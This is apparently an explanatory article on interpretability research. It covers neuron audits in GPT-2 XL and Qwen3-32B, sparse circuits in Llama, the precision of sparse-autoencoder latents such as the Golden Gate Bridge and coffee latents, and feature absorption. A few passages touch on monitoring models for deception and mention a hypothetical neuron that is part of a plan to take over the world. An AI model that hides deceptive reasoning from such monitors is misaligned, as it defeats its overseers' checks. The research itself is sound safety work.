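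He first described recursive generalization in a subsection of a 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, and now regards it as close to the opposite of superposition. In recursive generalization, each new meaning is close to one the neuron already had, so knowing the first meaning narrows down what the others could be. Superposition pairs things that rarely occur together, and many other such pairings would have worked equally well, so you can infer almost nothing about one meaning from another.

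An observer can easily mistake a neuron that responds to one thing for one that responds to an arbitrary mixture. In an example that thezvi quotes from the essay, a neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and some web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also suggested a connection to "pr".

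Superposition is still on his list of possible causes, along with bad tools, bad explanations made with those tools, and networks that learned poorly. But he rejects the original evidence for it. The circuit that spread a car signal into dog neurons was the only one of its kind that he and Olah showed, and the only one he ever saw. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

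If no later neuron reads the combination, that is a good argument against superposition in this circuit, because stored information is useless to the network unless something reads it. It is a weaker argument against superposition in general. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks whose features they knew, and Gurnee and colleagues found combinations of mixed neurons in the early layers of language models. Those neurons would be a natural place to test Cammarata's account. Researchers could follow them through training and check whether a chain like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" links their phrases.

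### The last layer of InceptionV1

InceptionV1's last layer was harder to interpret than neuron 4e:55. When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied the layer, they found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. He now blames problems with the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and says that weak interpretability tools made the result look even more incoherent than it was.

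He tested this by retraining the network with architectural changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, not to make the network more readable. He reports that with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. The smaller networks seem to have merged related features, as the toy networks sometimes did with correlated ones. Under the theory, a shortage of neurons should instead have pushed them into superposition.

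A clean network with a new architecture shows that messy neurons were avoidable, but not what caused them in the old one. So Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy late layers, and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He says they had spread too far into neighbouring meanings rather than picking up arbitrary new ones.

How much of this carries over to language models is uncertain. InceptionV1 only has to sort photographs into a thousand categories, so it may never run short of neurons, whereas a language model has to keep track of far more things. Cammarata's evidence comes from audits.

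### Two audits and the meaning of 90 per cent

The first audit returned to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons and estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. By the 2023 measure, about 8 neurons in such a sample would have passed, compared with about 350 now. The difference is too large to be sampling error, which is about 4 percentage points either way for a sample of this size.

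The second audit covered Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, and used a different unit, the pole, which is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In a network with ReLU, a neuron has only a positive pole. Many recent language models instead compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, the second of which can have either sign, so the activation can be positive or negative. Later layers can treat positive and negative activations differently, so it makes sense to ask separately what each pole responds to.

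In what he calls preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He says results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, and has promised details in a companion paper.

| Year | Network | What was counted | What qualified | Share |
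|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | all neurons | a written description with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | poles | one main job, often with related offshoots | roughly 90% |

Almost everything changed between the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures, including the network, the unit, the labelling tools and the test, so the increase is a poor measure of progress, though many readers took it as one. thezvi also objects that there was no like-for-like jump. The two GPT-2 XL figures are easier to compare because they cover the same neurons. They show that most of the increase comes from better tools or a more lenient test rather than from newer networks being cleaner. The totals don't separate the effect of the tools from that of the test.

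The test did become more lenient in at least one respect. To score above 0.7, a description must predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each passage. A neuron has "one main job" if a person or model judges that the things it responds to belong together. The neuron that fires on "iy" and "do it yourself" could fail the first test and pass the second.

Counting poles instead of neurons also matters. A neuron whose positive pole responds to cooking and whose negative pole responds to tax law would be clearly polysemantic, yet it would count as two clean poles. Even if we treat such a neuron as clean, 90 per cent of poles being clean does not mean that 90 per cent of neurons are. If a neuron's two poles were clean independently of each other, only 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles.

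Cammarata also discusses how weak an activation to include. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. He says that including weak activations mostly adds related things to the list of what a neuron responds to. When he considers only strong activations, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 per cent, though he notes that these samples were small.

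The Titanic neuron also activated in some apparently unrelated contexts. In many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text. The tools of 2023 therefore probably undercounted readable neurons, and current figures also depend on the tools used.

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the sparse-probing study, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

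Cammarata partly accepts this. He says the exact percentage depends on what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. He had removed the overall score from a draft, but put back a rough number because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. He thinks researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats those meanings as similar. He wants to know why they share a neuron.

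After that reply, the disagreement is about what counts as "similar". If the annotator decides this after seeing the list, nearly every list may seem to show a neuron with one main job. A useful control would be to mix passages that activate two different neurons, give them to the same annotator as if they came from one neuron, and count how often the annotator still reports one main job. A result of 90 per cent for real neurons would be impressive if the rate for mixed lists were 5 per cent, but would mean much less if it were 60 per cent.

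Nanda's other objection, made to Hindustan Times, is that even if neurons are readable, making sense of some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The underlying problem is real. A set of 300,000 neurons contains about 45 billion pairs, and labels for individual neurons do not describe what any pair does together. Head Topics reports his related argument that understanding a network requires explaining how its neurons connect into circuits.

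Cammarata agrees that the connections matter, and argues that they will make the work easier. In the passages thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a crossword, where each solved word limits what the others can be. A neuron's label has to fit the neurons that feed into it and the neurons it feeds, so errors should become visible as more neurons are labelled. He adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. His most optimistic claim, which he marks as highly speculative, is that studying neurons directly may be most of what interpretability needs.

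Some reactions from outside the field were far more enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. According to a post that thezvi quotes, people outside interpretability were celebrating, while interpretability researchers were saying that the work was fine.

The technical paper that could settle some of these points had not yet been released when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute. After the 30 October revision, Head Topics still described the findings as not peer reviewed. Until other researchers can examine the sampling, the annotators' instructions and the labels, the audits are one experienced researcher's estimate. They are good evidence that the old figure of 1.7 per cent badly understated how much of a network people can interpret, but weaker evidence for any particular new figure.

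### Circuits made of neurons

Given Nanda's argument about combinations, we need a different measurement, one that starts from a model's behaviour and looks for the neurons responsible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many neurons it takes to account for a behaviour, and whether sparse autoencoders can do it with fewer latents.

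The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Two of the four sentence patterns place a relative clause, such as "that the managers like", between or around the relevant words. For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

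To evaluate a circuit, they left its units alone and set all the others to their average value over the dataset. They then measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb form:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

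"With nothing" means every unit is set to its average. Suppose the full model has a difference of 3, the model with nothing has 0, the circuit on its own has 2.7, and the model without the circuit has 0.3. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because it produces the full difference on its own and the rest of the model produces none without it.

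There are too many subsets of neurons to test them all, so the researchers gave each neuron an attribution score and took those with the highest scores. The score is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the effect on m of a small change in that activation. If a neuron takes the value 2.0 on "parents" and 0.5 on "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to m, it scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

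That effect is hard to estimate because the layers in between are not linear. A common method, Integrated Gradients, averages the effect over several points between the two activation values. Arora and colleagues also used a newer method, RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the sentence being analysed. For example, the model's activation function multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. RelP fixes σ(x) at its value on that sentence, so the step becomes multiplication by a constant. RelP takes one backward pass through the network, whereas Integrated Gradients took ten in their set-up. Arora and colleagues used the linear version only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

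Two changes made the neuron circuits small. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, which the network computes by multiplying the neurons' activations by a matrix. Like the residual stream, that output has no privileged basis, so there was never much reason to expect its coordinates to mean anything. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Neurons were still somewhat behind latents with Integrated Gradients, and RelP closed the gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. (Their count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units.)

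The comparison was fair to the autoencoders. Their dictionaries were eight times as wide as the activations they reconstructed, and a circuit could also include the autoencoder's error term, the part of the activation that the latents fail to reconstruct. Further tests on two of Google's Gemma models supported the same conclusion, as did tests that found the circuits without using paired sentences.

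Subject-verb agreement is an easy case, though. The sentences follow templates, and the question has two possible answers. Setting a neuron to its average also helps, because this preserves whatever stays the same across the dataset. The 200 neurons therefore account for how the model chooses between "is" and "are" in these sentences, but not for what makes it expect a verb at all.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a task with a hidden intermediate step, in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for specific steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced the same task through latents.

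A circuit can be small even if its neurons are hard to read. All 200 neurons in the agreement circuit could have several other functions in other kinds of text, and the circuit would look the same because the test sentences don't involve those functions. A network of fully readable neurons might also need 50,000 of them for one decision. Cammarata's audits and the work of Arora and colleagues therefore give each other limited support, but together they undermine the assumption that individual neurons are useless as units of explanation, which was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders.

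### How a feature can spread over readable neurons

None of this requires every feature to have its own neuron. A layer might have three neurons that respond to V shapes, fur and metal. A cat produces the activations (1, 1, 0) and a car produces (1, 0, 1). Each neuron has a short and accurate description, yet neither cats nor cars have a neuron of their own. A later neuron can detect a cat by adding the first two activations and subtracting the third, which gives 2 for the cat and 0 for the car.

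The layer loses some information. All three neurons are on when a cat and a car appear together, and also when a teddy bear and a bullet train do. Someone who reads the three labels correctly still can't tell which objects are in the picture. An image network avoids some of this confusion because its neurons respond to one part of the picture at a time.

A general concept can also be spread over many specific neurons. Suppose a large network has 100 neurons for 100 equally common types of car. Each neuron has perfect precision as a car detector, but a recall of only 0.01. The direction for "car" weights them equally, so its cosine similarity with each neuron is 1/√100, or 0.1. By that measure, "car" is highly distributed, even though the neurons are all easy to interpret. If larger networks do have narrower neurons, as Cammarata says, then as networks grow, individual neurons should become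 easier to interpret and many general concepts should spread over more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues saw something like this in their probes, where some concepts acquired a dedicated neuron in larger models and others split into finer concepts.

Cammarata expects the same of concepts that matter for safety. He says "deception" is a useful starting point, but the parts of a network that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that nobody will know without looking. If so, a researcher would need either a long list of neurons or a direction that combines them to monitor a model for deception.

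A third kind of spread, in which a feature activates many neurons weakly, would be missed by audits of strong activations. A feature that raises a single neuron by 1 moves the activation vector by a distance of 1. A feature that raises each of 1,000 neurons by only 0.05 moves it by 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. The second feature gives a larger signal to any later neuron whose input weights align with its direction, although it looks like noise on each of the 1,000 neurons. An auditor who examined such a layer one neuron at a time could label every neuron correctly and still not find the feature. Elhage and colleagues found a mild version of this spread in their toy networks when features were neither common nor very rare.

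## The Arabic-script and Golden Gate Bridge features: how precise they are

Sparse autoencoders were meant to find features spread so thinly across neurons that examining one neuron at a time would miss them. Two latents from Anthropic, an Arabic-script detector from October 2023 and a Golden Gate Bridge detector from May 2024, did much to shape what people expected of the method.

### An Arabic detector in a one-layer model

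Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then fitted sparse autoencoders of several sizes to its activations. In the 4,096-latent dictionary they examined most closely, one latent fired on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script.

Arabic script makes precision easy to measure. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts the script in its own blocks, so a program can recognise it without anyone judging what the text is about. The researchers gave each string s the score

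log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which is positive if the string is likelier in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. They say openly that they picked this latent, and others for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 strings, because such scores were easy to define.

Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fires, so the latent's precision is 0.81. Precision is 0.25 where the latent is barely active and 0.98 where its activation is above 5. Even among the weakest activations, Arabic script is about 190 times more common than in the training text.

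Bricken and colleagues give no single figure for recall, but they report a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the Arabic score over 40 million tokens. If both were on-off variables, that correlation and a precision of 0.81 would imply a recall of roughly 0.68, but the reported correlation also depends on how strongly the latent fires.

Many of the misses follow a pattern. In a random sample, the latent failed to fire on five instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic latent fired on exactly those. When the tokenizer splits a character in two, the original latent fires only on the last piece, and a third latent fires on the first. The dictionary divides Arabic script among several latents, so a researcher who monitors only the best one will miss text that the group would catch.

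Some apparent errors come from the scores used to check the latents. The DNA score recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it missed, for example, triplets separated by spaces. In the samples the researchers examined where the score and the DNA latent disagreed, the latent was right in all but two cases. The base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38 with its score. The researchers attribute this mainly to hexadecimal strings, which the score counted as base64 but a separate latent handled.

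None of the 512 neurons resembled the Arabic latent. Only one had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples contained it. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In the latent's direction, 27 neurons had a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative. Neel Nanda, who replicated the core results on another one-layer model, found that a single neuron accounted well for 4 per cent of the directions and two to ten neurons for another 4 per cent. The other 92 per cent were spread across more neurons. So a feature can have fairly clear boundaries and still involve many neurons.

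The network also used the latent. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

To see how typical such latents were, the researcher Adam Jermyn rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He divided each one's activation range into 11 equal intervals and rated samples from every interval. The median latent interval scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. He rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, and found that samples from stronger intervals matched the descriptions better than those from weaker ones.

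### The bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the network. One latent in the largest dictionary fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and on pictures of it, although they had trained the dictionary on text alone.

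Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge can't be identified by character set, so Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade about 1,000 activations of each of four latents they had chosen for their straightforward meanings.

| Rating | How the description relates to the text on which the latent fires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to a distant part of the passage |
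| 2 | Loosely related, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text |

When the features fired strongly, the text closely matched their descriptions, and ratings of the match fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Another feature responded to transport infrastructure such as trains, ferries and tunnels, and fired weakly on text such as repair instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

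Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes. How strongly the feature fires might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or overlapping directions might interfere within Claude itself. The description might also be slightly wrong. Under the first two explanations, the feature is graded and its weak firings are informative. If the cause is interference or a poor autoencoder, the weak firings are noise. If the description is wrong, the ratings aren't evidence about how crisp the feature is. The ratings alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

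The researchers did only a basic check of recall, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. On every sentence, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. But these sentences name the bridge outright, so they are among the easiest examples to detect.

The steering experiment made the latent famous. When the researchers clamped it (fixed its value regardless of the input) at ten times the highest activation they had observed, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version online for 24 hours as a research demonstration, announced in *Golden Gate Claude*. Clamping the transport latent at five times its maximum changed the model's advice for getting to a nearby grocery store from walking to walking across the bridge.

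This is good evidence that the direction affects the output as its description predicts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary activations, because the experiment used ten times the highest activation the network produced on the researchers' own text.

### Why the strongest examples flatter a latent

Soon afterwards, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the latent's median firing was "irrelevant" to the bridge on Anthropic's own rating scale. The notes compare naming the latent after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". Water drowns people in extreme cases, but the name would mislead anyone who wanted to know what water usually does.

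A latent typically fires strongly a few times and weakly many times. Suppose a latent fires 1,000 times in a text. Fifty firings have a strength of 10, and all of them concern the bridge. The other 950 have a strength of 0.5, and 95 of those concern the bridge. The top 20 examples will all concern the bridge, so the latent will look like a perfect bridge detector to someone who checks only those, but its precision over all its firings is 145 out of 1,000, or 0.145.

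Sampling from equal intervals of activation, as Jermyn did, only partly solves this. An interval near the top counts as much as one near the bottom, even if the bottom one contains nearly all the firings. His median of 12 therefore describes the median interval, and the median firing could be much less interpretable. The LessWrong notes suggest printing, beside each interval, the share of firings that fall into it.

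The gap between strong and typical firings varies from one latent to another. The Arabic latent has a precision of 0.81 across all its firings, including the weakest, so most of them were on Arabic script. Two latents with equally convincing top examples can differ greatly in precision, so top examples alone don't show how precise a latent is.

### Whether weak firings matter

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic answer that interpreting large activations correctly matters most because they affect the output most. In a one-layer model, this follows almost directly from the architecture, since a latent's contribution to the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. In a deeper model, later layers could amplify a small activation or suppress a large one, and the researchers concede that they have no conclusive argument for that case.

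In the invented example, 14.5 per cent of the latent's firings concern the bridge. Weighting each firing by its strength raises that share to 56 per cent, but weak firings still supply nearly half of the latent's total activation.

Templeton and colleagues offer some evidence that weak activations are dispensable. They observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can improve precision without adding much reconstruction error. However, a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model's behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong notes says, without giving figures, that removing weak activations does some harm to a model's predictions, but less than removing strong ones.

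Weak activations of many latents can add up, just as a feature spread weakly over many neurons can. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token in Claude 3 Sonnet. If one latent has a value of 10 and 299 others have a value of 0.5, with directions close to perpendicular, the weak ones together move the activation vector by about 0.5 × √299, or 8.6, which is nearly as far as the strong one moves it. The same commenter suggests that "deception" might be represented by several latents that activate weakly together, none of them labeled "deception".

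As evidence against this, the commenter cites a latent for errors in code. It fired on division by zero and on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed it, Claude predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault weren't there. If many other latents had been representing the error weakly, suppressing this one might not have changed the prediction. But the researchers clamped it to minus five times its maximum rather than to zero, which could have overpowered any weak signals from elsewhere.

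Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point to a footnote in "Scaling Monosemanticity" on predicting the effect of removing a latent. Activation predicted this effect much less well than attribution, an estimate that also takes the latent's direction into account. So the most active latent on a token isn't necessarily the one with the largest effect there. This compares different latents, though, and any single latent may still have more effect when it fires strongly than when it fires weakly.

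How much a latent's weak activations matter depends on what the latent is used for. An engineer who only needs to detect when a concept is present can ignore everything below a high threshold, but a researcher trying to explain an output can't discard weak activations so easily, because they may be part of the explanation.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's findings carry over to a public model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model, o4-mini, had written the descriptions of the latents.

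The researchers first looked for a well-behaved latent and found one in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". They wrote four sentences for each level of Anthropic's rating scale, and the latent's activation rose with each level. Boosting the latent changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

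In layer 29, a latent with the description "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". It seems to respond to the token "coff", whatever word that token begins. Steering supported this reading. When the latent was suppressed, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with the synonym "casket" instead of its usual "coffin".

This latent behaves quite consistently, so the problem is mainly its description. The error could easily go unnoticed in text that mentions coffee much more often than coffins. If there are 95 mentions of coffee for every five of coffins, the latent will have a precision of 0.95 as a coffee detector. In text that mostly mentions coffins, it would be nearly useless for that purpose. Similarly, a latent described as responding to Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Boosting it changed the answer to a geography question from Algeria to Morocco, but also made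 the model write about mornings when the prompt was about the start of a day.

The researchers also tested how far three coffee latents depend on the surrounding words, by presenting words alone and in short phrases.

| Description | Where the latent fires | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|
| References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee (layer 18) | After "cup of" or "drank", even if the next word is "poison" | Very strong: it does not fire on "coffee" alone |
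| Topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects and cultural significance (layer 17) | Weakly on "coffee" or "caffeine" alone, most strongly near other coffee terms | Strong but predictable: it fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| Mentions of coffee and related terms (layer 18) | On "coffee" and related words | Little: surrounding nonsense makes no difference |

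The drinks latent may have a coherent function, such as marking that a drink is about to be named. If so, it fires correctly on "cup of poison" and only its description is wrong. The layer 17 latent's context dependence is harmless, because a mention of Africa in a passage about coffee does concern the origins of coffee. A reader could not have told from the descriptions which of the three latents works on an isolated word.

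The descriptions also failed to distinguish similar latents. Layer 18 has five latents whose descriptions mention coffee or something close to it, possibly because a large dictionary splits one concept among several latents. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each description, such as "latte art" for café culture, and tested all five latents on every one. After the activations were rescaled to make them comparable, the intended latent responded most strongly for only two of the five lists.

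Ten phrases are a small test, and the researchers say they lacked the resources for a representative one. They chose their examples and did not measure how often latents fire falsely, so the study doesn't show what share of latents behave like the coffin one. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern for any tool meant for safety-critical use. That seems right for a tool that relies on the descriptions alone, but the failures seem less worrying if someone tests the particular latent first.

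### Firing on new examples

Templeton and colleagues had found recall difficult to measure, but a more practical method appeared in 2025. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent had fired, including the ten on which it fired most strongly, and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. They defined sensitivity as the share of new passages on which the latent fired. The method uses no written description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower a good latent's score.

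They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents they could test, 1,347 had a high automated interpretability score, at least 0.9. The new passages resembled each latent's own examples, but 82 of these high-scoring latents (about 6 per cent) fired on no more than half of the passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth.

The failed passages might have been poor imitations by the language model, so Tian and colleagues mixed 62 of them with real examples and with passages written for unrelated latents. People then compared the passages with each latent's examples without knowing which were which. They judged 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine ones, so most of the misses were real.

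Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. At the larger size, a latent fails to activate on roughly one in seven passages where it should. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in smaller experiments with seven types of autoencoder. Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better and contain latents that are easier to interpret, so those measures alone would not reveal the decline.

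These averages probably overstate the dictionaries' sensitivity. To be included, a latent had to fire on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens and keep firing on at least 90 per cent of its examples after the researchers shortened them. This excluded 51 per cent of latents at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger. The precaution was reasonable, since a latent that needs a long context would otherwise fail because the context was too short, but it leaves out rare latents and probably many complicated ones. The test also counts any firing as a success, however weak, and counting only strong firings would lower sensitivity or leave it unchanged.

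### Latents that are nearly always on

Some latents have the opposite problem and fire on a large share of all tokens. Researchers call these latents dense, and they are unexpected in a method that rewards sparsity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several that kept appearing in dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The densest is active on about 40 per cent of tokens and fires more strongly on tokens later in the text. Another is active on about 35 per cent and fires more strongly on earlier tokens. Both are easy to interpret, but they are not simply on or off, because position in a text is a matter of degree.

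The same work found pairs of dense latents that pointed in nearly opposite directions. In each pair, the less dense latent seemed uninterpretable, and the researchers suspected that it was a by-product of imperfect training and cancelled the other latent's mistakes.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, in which the pairs reconstruct particular directions in the residual stream. Two latents might be needed because a latent's value can't be negative. If activations along some direction range from −3 to 3, one latent can cover the positive half and another, pointing the opposite way, can cover the negative half. If the activations are rarely near zero, each latent might then fire on about half of all tokens.

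Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the language model or from the autoencoder's training. They removed the directions that dense latents occupy from the activations and trained new autoencoders on what was left. This suppressed new dense latents, which should have appeared anyway if density were an accident of training. Sun and colleagues also identified several roles for dense latents, including tracking position, marking parts of speech and regulating how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next words.

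That doesn't make the descriptions of dense latents accurate. Ronge and colleagues found a latent in Llama that fires on 96.67 per cent of tokens and whose description refers to discussions of climate change. If one token in 1,000 came from such a discussion and the latent fired on all of them, its precision would be only about 0.001. Its strongest firings may well concern climate change, which would explain the description.

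For some other latents, even the strongest firing is uninformative. Ronge and colleagues found a latent, described as responding to weight loss, that reached its maximum of 100.5 only on the marker that opens every text. Such a maximum could also distort steering, because researchers often express steering strength as a multiple of it. If the latent never exceeded 5 on ordinary words, clamping it at ten times its maximum would set it to 1,005, when the researcher might have intended 50.

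## First-letter features: splitting and missing cases

Tian and colleagues found that latents in larger dictionaries miss more of the passages on which they should fire, but their test could not show why. The causes are easier to find when researchers know every instance of a concept in advance. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose such a concept, the first letter of a word. A language model has to learn which letter a token begins with, because it receives each token as a unit and not as a string of letters, but researchers can read the letter directly from the text.

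The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders they used had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Each prompt contained worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream at the new word itself.

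The researchers used a linear probe for each letter as the reference and compared it with the latent whose encoder weights were most closely aligned with the probe. These latents did not match the probes' average F1 in any dictionary. The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of latents active per token. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. No single L0 was best for every letter.

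### The latent that missed "short"

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter.

A different latent, 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

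Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on that contribution by ablating latents, which means setting them to zero, one at a time. For each ablation, they measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the S of "short" from the part of latent 1085 that lies along the S direction.

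In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover, and a more specific latent fires instead. Latent 6510 fails to fire on "short", but a reader could not tell this from its strongest examples.

### Why the loss favours a gap

The gap follows from the autoencoder's sparsity penalty. Suppose the network stores "starts with S" along (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" along (0, 1). If we ignore whatever is specific to "sun", the token "sun" gives the activation vector (1, 0) and "short" gives (1, 1). The table compares two dictionaries, each with one S latent and one "short" latent.

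| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights of the S latent | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Encoder weights of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (0, 1.414) |
| Direction of the S latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Activations on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.414 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
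| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.414 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly, so the error term of the loss is zero for both. If a text contains 50 S-tokens, five of which are "short", the activations add up to 45 + 5 × 2 = 55 without absorption and 45 + 5 × 1.414 = 52.1 with it. Any positive sparsity penalty therefore gives the dictionary with absorption a lower loss, even though its S latent fires on only 45 of the 50 S-tokens, a recall of 0.9 instead of 1.

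Chanin and colleagues prove a general version, in which a number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The S latent's encoder weights are the S direction minus δ times the "short" direction, and the "short" latent's direction is its own plus δ times the S direction. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the expected sparsity cost is

p₁₁ (2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the share with S alone. The cost falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer, which makes the saving look larger than in the table. If every direction must have length 1, the cost of a "short" token is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

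Limiting the number of active latents in an autoencoder creates a similar incentive, because representing "short" with one latent instead of two lets another latent be active. In a toy network with known features, batch top-k training also produced absorption.

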